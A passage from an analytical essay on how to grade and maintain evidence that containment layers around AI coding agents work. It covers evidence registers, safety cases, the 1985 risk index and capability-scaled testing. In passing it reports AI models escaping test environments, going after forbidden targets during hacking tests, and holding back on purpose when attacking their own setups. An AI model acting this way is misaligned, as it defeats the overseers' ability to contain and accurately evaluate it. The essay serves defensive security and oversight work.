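An overlay that did include AC-25 would have to specify which components the requirement covers for it to be useful. If the reference monitor includes the Linux kernel underneath a sandbox, hardly any developers of current coding agents could claim that their monitor is small enough to analyse completely. Many could if the monitor includes only the proxy, but the kernel would still be in the trusted computing base.

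### Evidence that expires

The certificates of the 1980s described one version of a product, often an old one. R-BED tries to solve this by giving each piece of evidence an entry in a register. The entry lists the exact model, prompts, tools, permissions and control settings behind the result, as well as a review date and, optionally, an expiry date. It also states which components the evidence depends on and whether each dependency is critical, relevant or peripheral. When a component changes, the register applies these default effects:

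| Size of the change | If the dependency is critical | If it is relevant | If it is peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | None | None |
| Minor | Retest | Review | None |
| Major | Evidence becomes invalid | Retest | Review |

"Review" means that a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means that nobody may use the evidence for a new decision until someone repeats the test, though an existing permission to operate can continue until a stated deadline. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported goes back to unresolved. A permission to operate can't extend past the expiry date of any evidence it depends on.

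If the owner of the coding agent switches to a new model, that counts as a major change. The 299 forced attempts came from a script and hardly depend on the model, so a review of them is enough. The red-team exercise in which the old model searched for gaps depends critically on the model, so it becomes invalid. The argument about routes doesn't involve the model, so it still holds. If the owner instead gives the proxy permission to change more repositories, the owner has to redo the argument and the scripted attempts, but the evidence that the container has no network interface remains valid.

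This is better than a certificate that covers either everything or nothing. It also deals with users who switch protections off, because each entry includes control settings among its components, but someone has to report the change. A company that runs its own agents can have its software report it. A vendor whose customers edit their own settings would often not know about the change, so its evidence would in practice still describe the default configuration.

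The register also covers only the dependencies that people have declared. Suppose the owner listed the container and the proxy as dependencies of the route analysis but forgot the agent's tools. If someone then adds a tool with its own credential for the hosting site, the register shows no effect, although the analysis now misses a route. Srivastava treats an undeclared dependency as a defect in the record, and evidence with no declared dependencies needs a retest after any change larger than a patch. The retest rule doesn't help when a list is missing only one item, which is the more likely mistake.

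Small changes can also add up. At three patches a week, an agent's scaffold would change almost forty times in 90 days, the longest permission R-BED suggests for its highest monitoring tier. None of those changes would trigger a review of evidence for which the scaffold is only a relevant dependency. Srivastava acknowledges that the register doesn't model accumulated change and advises each organisation to set a limit on it.

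Evidence can also weaken while the system stays the same. The kernel flaws that OpenAI's model discovered already existed, but their discovery weakened the evidence that relied on the kernel. An owner can list such a discovery as an event that invalidates an entry, but the table of changes has no row for it. Brundage and colleagues want a broader condition, under which audit findings lapse automatically once a key assumption fails. At AAL-3 the auditors would run their own monitoring to detect this, so they would not depend on the company to report changes. This requires access that few companies have given anyone.

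### A level or a safety case

A safety case for the coding agent would start with a claim, such as "this agent can change only the test repository". It would then give the premises about the container, the credential, the site and the proxy, with the evidence for each. It would also list assumptions that no test of the proxy can check, for example that the site runs no automated jobs with wider access. A buyer who needs those jobs would learn from the safety case, but not from the label "L3", that the argument doesn't apply to their site.

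OpenAI adopted this approach for its own training in guidelines published on 28 September 2026. It wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star". It doubts they can yet be as rigorous as safety cases for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

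According to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the documentation has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Containment requires several layers of protection around both the sandbox and its host infrastructure, continuous red-teaming, and unalterable records of the agents' activity. If someone discovers a problem that could undermine the case, such as a new vulnerability, OpenAI is to start its plan to pause all affected runs.

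OpenAI's doubts about rigour apply more to the alignment part than to containment, because an argument that a model has no harmful tendencies depends on a neural network that nobody can analyse completely. Showing that a container has no network interface is ordinary engineering, and there seems to be no reason to hold that argument to a lower standard than one about an aircraft's wiring. This no longer holds if the argument also depends on the model being unable to find flaws in the container.

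Safety cases are hard to compare because two vendors may each present 80 pages with different claims and assumptions, and few buyers have the expertise to judge either. A level lets a buyer or regulator set a minimum in a few words, which is why the Orange Book's defenders liked fixed classes. But vendors can also stop once they meet the minimum. A rule that required "L2" without stating a failure rate would probably improve assurance as little as the C2 mandate did.

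A more serious objection to safety cases is that the people who write them choose the evidence and usually want the project to go ahead. A fluent argument can also make a weak test look adequate. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives about weak security months before the company's models escaped their test environments. Executives replied that testing had to go as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. A safety case written under that pressure might have left the warnings out.

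The September guidelines address this in several ways. Another team member writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The leaders in charge of a run are held accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews, and auditors are to get enough access to check whether the case is valid.

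The dissenting report is the most promising of these because it puts the strongest known objection on record before the decision. However, its author is still a colleague, probably I0 or I1 on R-BED's independence scale, and has no veto. The people with a veto have reasons to care about release dates. The two employees had a way to raise their concern but no power to make anyone act on it, and under the guidelines a junior dissenter would still depend on a senior leader for that. Auditors could change the incentives if they read both the dissent and the team's response and could publish their own view.

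Levels and safety cases can also work together. Under Brundage and colleagues' scheme, AAL-2 auditors verify most or all aspects of a company's safety cases, and AAL-3 auditors verify every material aspect. The case then contains the argument, and the level indicates how thoroughly outsiders have checked it. A short case with an R-BED level beside each control would be more useful to the coding agent's owner than one overall grade, because the owner could still see a single weak premise.

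### What anyone has tried

Few of these schemes have a track record. Srivastava writes that none of R-BED's components "has been empirically validated". The refund agent and all its test results are invented, and the software released so far covers some of the record-keeping and statistics but not the control ladder or the evidence register. Sure's cases are also illustrations, and Sure suggests trying CAGE-1 on three to five agents before wider use. AARM is a specification without an implementation.

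Audits have got further. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that early pilots of AAL-1 had taken place. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. The assessments that four outside organisations are to carry out inside OpenAI may go beyond AAL-1, depending on how much time and access the assessors get.

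Safety cases are also in use, at least at one company. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that it had introduced them, and that a model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. Outsiders can't yet tell whether a safety case has ever stopped a run.

The best-documented trial tested a more general scheme. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) built an assessment process that includes interviews with people ranging from managers to those affected by the system, and a matrix for rating the maturity of the system's development process. They applied it to a document-tagging tool at a large private firm and to a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, then interviewed six experts. The process was usable in both organisations and identified problems specific to each system. But neither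 tool was an agent with an enforcement layer, and Kim and colleagues didn't try to show that a better development process leads to better results.

A buyer of a graded control needs higher grades to mean better resistance to attack. This can't be assumed, because products certified under the Common Criteria fared no better under attack than uncertified ones. Researchers could test it fairly directly for enforcement layers by grading twenty of them, giving the same red team the same budget to attack each one without revealing the grades, and checking whether the higher-graded layers hold out longer. Srivastava's validation plan includes a related hypothesis, that a control's measured effectiveness predicts how well it later contains failures in operation. Nobody has yet run any of the plan's seven studies.

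## How the required evidence should rise with capability

Even if someone showed that higher grades mean better resistance to attack, the owner of the coding agent would still need to know which grade to ask for. In 1985 the US military had a rule for choosing a grade that compared how sensitive the data was with how far the military trusted the users, but ignored how skilled the users were.

### The risk index of 1985

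The centre that evaluated products under the Orange Book also advised managers on which class to buy. In the DoD Computer Security Center's *Computer Security Requirements* (1985), the manager rates the most sensitive data on the system from 0 to 7 ($R_{\max}$), rates the clearance of the least trusted user on a matching scale ($R_{\min}$), and subtracts:

$$\text{risk index} = R_{\max} - R_{\min}$$

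The index then determines the minimum class. The classes below are for systems whose application programmers might have planted malicious code, which is the safer assumption for an agent that writes and runs its own programs.

| Risk index | Example | Minimum class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every user has clearance for all the data | C2 in most cases |
| 1 | Confidential clearance, Secret data | B1 |
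| 2 | Secret clearance, Top Secret data | B2 |
| 3 | No clearance, Secret data | B3 |
| 4 | Authorisation for sensitive unclassified data only, Top Secret data | A1 |
| 5 to 7 | No clearance, Top Secret data | No class is enough |

Suppose a system held Top Secret data, and some of its users had only a Secret clearance. The data rated 5 and the clearance 3, so the index was 2 and the system had to be at least B2. The gap between Secret data, which rated 3, and Top Secret data was wider than the others because the Center judged that losing Top Secret data would do much graver damage. At an index of 5 or more, the organisation had to add physical, personnel or administrative safeguards, because no computer of the time could provide enough protection.

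A companion volume, the DoD Computer Security Center's *Technical Rationale Behind CSC-STD-003-85* (1985), shows how easily the index can rise. A system with Secret data and Confidential-cleared users has an index of 1 and needs B1. If it also sends unreviewed reports to people without a clearance, those people count as indirect users and the index rises to 3. People whose input nobody reliably reviews count as users too.

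By that reasoning, anyone who writes a web page the coding agent reads is an uncleared user. If the owner's private code counts as sensitive but unclassified, the index is 1 and the minimum class is B1. The minimum class would still be B1 if the owner replaced a model that can barely write a script with one that can break into the kernel.

### What a clearance measures

For a Secret clearance, investigators typically searched FBI files and a defence index of earlier investigations. The most thorough Top Secret investigation went back 15 years and included the neighbourhoods where the person had lived. A clearance is evidence that someone is unlikely to want to find a flaw in an operating system, but the investigation does not measure their ability to find one.

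Ignoring users' skill was tolerable when the users were people, since few users of a military computer could have broken into it even if they had tried. But every copy of a model has the same skills, so an owner who runs a thousand copies of a skilled model has a thousand skilled users.

Two Navy specialists, Landwehr and Lubbes, already thought the rule too simple. Their paper, *Determining Security Requirements for Complex Systems with the Orange Book*, kept the difference between the user's clearance and the data's classification but added scores for the user's terminal, the connection, and what the system lets the user do. In their example, a ship-tracking system's data includes several compartments of Top Secret material, but some subscribers have only Secret clearances. With the same clearances and data, the system needs B2 if those subscribers can only receive reports, B3 if they get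 personal computers, and A1 if they can also submit transactions over a real-time network.

This is closer to what agents require, but it scores an agent's access, not its skill. Every agent with a shell and a network connection gets the highest score on all three added factors.

The closest equivalent to a clearance for a model is a test of whether it breaks rules when it has the chance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes such a test for Astra, a model with far greater hacking skill than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. On this evidence, the more skilled model was also better behaved, so skill and trustworthiness need to be measured separately.

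Astra's good behaviour probably should not lower the evidence its enforcement layer needs in the way a clearance lowers the risk index. Fewer forbidden attempts mean less expected harm, but the layer exists partly in case the estimate of the model's behaviour is wrong. If an owner accepts a weaker layer because the model did well on a behaviour test, both protections depend on that test. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for Astra despite its good test result.

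### How evidence ages

A model's skill matters because much of the evidence about an enforcement layer depends on assumptions about the kind of opponent it faces, even if they are unstated. Current models have defeated ordinary isolation in tests, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

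A test that finds no flaws is weaker evidence once agents become more skilled than the tester. Rashidi describes a study of denylists, which are lists of shell commands that an agent may not run. The researchers had a language model propose ways around 1,709 lists from GitHub and tried each proposal in a sandbox. Depending on the type of bypass, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists failed. Many of the lists had presumably seemed adequate to the people who wrote them, and the lists hadn't changed since.

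A design argument stops being valid when someone learns to break a component it assumed was safe. In 2024 a flaw came to light in runc, a program that many container systems use to start containers, that allowed an escape to the host's files. Designs based on runc had not changed, but one of their premises was now false. The maintainers fixed that flaw, though the next one would have the same effect.

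Developers could make this kind of ageing easier to notice by writing beside each assumption how much skill it would take to break it. For example, "the container has no network interface" is a fact about the configuration, while "the agent can't escape the container" holds only against agents that can't find or use a flaw in the software underneath. When a more skilled model arrives, the owner would know which assumptions to re-examine.

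Proofs lose their value most slowly as agents become more capable. A theorem about the function *allow* covers every path, including ones that only a brilliant attacker would try, so a more skilled agent gains nothing by choosing its inputs more cleverly. But it can still attack the theorem's assumptions. For example, Agenra relies on Python to protect the monitor, which may be safe with an agent that only makes clumsy mistakes, but not with one that looks for flaws in Python.

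### OpenAI's rule for Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, requires safeguards before release for any model that reaches the "High" capability threshold. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal.

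OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capability for Astra. By 18 August, it required its strictest security safeguards for all work involving Astra or models for cybersecurity, on the grounds that Astra models may have critical capability. Monitoring requirements also rose with capability. OpenAI required monitoring for models at least as capable as Sol in all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, and for Astra whenever it used tools.

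Under one of the new requirements, compromising a single workload or supporting service must not be enough to give an agent unauthorised access to the internet or to other internal networks.

Testers can check this rule by taking control of each component in turn, as if an agent had already broken into it, and trying to escape from there. Each component needs its own exercise. Because the testers don't have to find the first flaw, the result depends less on their skill than an ordinary red-team result does, and it should stay valid for longer.

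The coding agent's setup would fail because its proxy has both the credential and the connection to the outside. To fix this, the owner could put a firewall on a separate machine that allows connections only to the few addresses the agent needs, and use a credential that works only for the test repository. An agent in control of the proxy could still damage the test repository, but it would need a second flaw to do more.

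A skilled enough agent may find that second flaw. The rule still helps then, because the agent has to keep working after its first break-in, which gives the monitors time to detect it. The rule offers much less protection if the same flaw affects both barriers.

### Authority and consequence

In CAGE-1 and R-BED, the required evidence depends on what an agent may do and how bad the result could be. Srivastava rates a consequence as high if it is severe or irreversible, whether or not a control exists. An owner therefore can't rate the loss of the main repository as minor just because a proxy protects the repository.

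There are good reasons for this view. Even a weak agent can wipe a production database by mistake if it has the password, but a highly capable agent can't do so without tools. Owners can also list an agent's permissions without waiting for anyone to measure the model's capability. The Center reasoned similarly in 1985. It acknowledged that the severity of the threat affects risk, but used only the index because managers could apply it uniformly.

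R-BED's own formula for expected loss shows what consequence leaves out. In simplified notation, let $F$ be a failure, $H$ the event that it causes harm despite the controls, and $S$ the size of the harm:

$$E[\text{loss}] = P(F)\times P(H\mid F)\times E[S\mid F,H]$$

Srivastava doesn't offer this as a forecasting model, but it helps to separate the two considerations. Suppose the coding agent attempts a forbidden change in one task out of 1,000, a successful change costs $50,000, and the owner will accept an expected loss of $1 per task. The layer may let through at most 2% of forbidden attempts, and 149 trials in which it blocks every attempt would support that limit with 95% confidence. If a successful change cost $500,000, the limit would be 0.2% and the owner would need 1,497 such trials.

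Now suppose the owner installs a more skilled model that attempts forbidden changes just as rarely. The cost and the 2% limit stay the same. But the new model's attempts will be better than the ones in the test, so the 149 trials no longer show that the layer meets the limit.

A sensible rule is based on both the consequences of a failure, which determine how low the failure rate has to be, and the model's capability, which determines whose attacks the tester has to measure that rate against.

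Capability also affects the consequences themselves. R-BED calls for an inventory of the actions a system can cause, but an agent that escapes its container may gain whatever access the host has, including access nobody listed in the inventory. Even if an owner rates the consequences as if every control had failed, their severity depends on how far the agent could get, which depends partly on its skill.

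### Capability measured late

A rule that depends on a model's capability works only if someone measures that capability in time. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, 25 days after announcing that it couldn't rule this out. If the stricter rules had applied only after confirmation, Astra would have spent those days under the weaker ones. Acting on a suspicion disrupts work, and in mid-August a significant number of OpenAI's workloads were still on hold until staff could move them to more secure environments. A false alarm would have caused about as much disruption, but that seems acceptable when the alternative is to discover the capability through an escape.

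The measurements were also imperfect. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show how much more a model could do, and OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have been trained on the material. OpenAI built a replacement test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and during that test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. The published results also come from a version with the wider access that OpenAI gives to people doing defensive security work, and the default product would presumably do less. A capability rating therefore applies to a model with particular settings and tools, and it may be too low if someone later gives the model better tools.

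Most owners can't run such tests, so they have to rely on the developer's rating. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical for cybersecurity. If a coding agent lets its user switch models, the owner should plan for the most capable model the settings allow.

It also helps if the owner tests the layer by having the agent's own model attack a copy of the setup, with the source code and plenty of time. Then nobody has to place that model on an absolute scale of capability. But the layer will look stronger than it is if the model holds back, and OpenAI has already caught a model doing so on this kind of task.

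### Three agents behind the same layer

The following table is an illustration, not an existing standard. All three agents run in the same container, behind the same proxy, with the same permissions. The owner can undo any damage and accepts a failure rate of 1 in 100.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Makes mistakes, and tries another tool when one refuses | Finds wrong settings and uses published flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-protected software |
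| Design | A reviewed list of routes | Also a search for stray credentials and unsafe settings | Also an argument that no single broken component opens a way out |
| Tests | 299 clean scripted attempts over the listed routes | Also an attack by a tester at least as skilled as the agent | Also continual attacks by the strongest model available, and exercises that start inside each component |
| Code | An ordinary review of the proxy | Also a current record of installed security updates | Also proofs that the proxy decides correctly and that malformed requests can't take it over |
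| Why | Its failures are accidents, which a script can imitate | It searches, so a fixed script misses much of what it would try | It can break components that A and B have to leave alone |
| When to look again | A route, rule or setting changes | Also when someone publishes a relevant flaw | Also when a more capable model appears |

If the damage were irreversible, the owner might insist on 1 in 1,000. Even agent A would then need 2,995 scripted attempts, though it still wouldn't need the proofs. Extra scripted attempts would add little evidence for agent C, because it would look for flaws that no script covers.

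The evidence for agent C may also be out of reach. A small company probably can't pay for continual attacks by the strongest model, and no proof exists for the container's kernel. The bottom row of the 1985 table is a good precedent. No available class was enough for the systems in that row, so managers had to add other safeguards. Landwehr and Lubbes suggested restricting what users could do if a project had to settle for a less secure computer. The owner of agent C can likewise take away the credential, or have a person read every change and then move it out of the container. OpenAI instead waited until its new requirements were in place before restarting a large training run on 28 August.

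Since GPT-6.2 Astra is on sale, many owners may already have something close to agent C but only the evidence suited to agent A. They can't make the model less skilled, so the quickest remedy is usually to give it less access.

### Cheaper proof and cheaper attack

AI has made both proofs and attacks much cheaper. The 948 kernel flaws described earlier cost about $1,300 each to find and exploit. OpenAI expects models to soon do most security work, including defence against other models, and hopes this will let safeguards grow along with capability.

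Whether the defence keeps up probably depends on how much there is to defend. Suppose a component has $N$ flaws. Each one survives the defender's search with probability $s$, and an attacker finds a surviving flaw with probability $f$. If the flaws are independent, the chance that the attacker finds at least one is

$$1-(1-sf)^N$$

The numbers here are invented. With $s=0.01$ and $f=0.3$, the attacker succeeds 95% of the time against a component with 1,000 flaws, but only 1.5% of the time against one with five. If AI improves both sides, so that $s$ falls to 0.001 and $f$ rises to 0.9, the attacker's chances drop to 59% against the large component and 0.45% against the small one. Both are safer, but nobody should rely on the large one to contain agent C.

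Proof increases the advantage of small components over large systems, because it can remove a whole class of flaws from a small component at once, including flaws that no search would have found. Large systems also keep changing, and each change can add new flaws. When proof and attack both take little effort, Anderson's requirement for a small monitor is therefore more valuable than it was in 1972.

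OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", in which AI gives defenders a real but perhaps temporary advantage. That is plausible when the attackers don't yet have the best models. It is much less plausible when a company has to contain its own newest model, because that model is also its best tester. The company does have the source code, and it can redesign the system and stop the job. It can use those advantages to move the decisions that matter into a layer small enough to prove correct. If it relies on the Linux kernel as its only barrier, it has to find and fix flaws faster than each new model can discover them.
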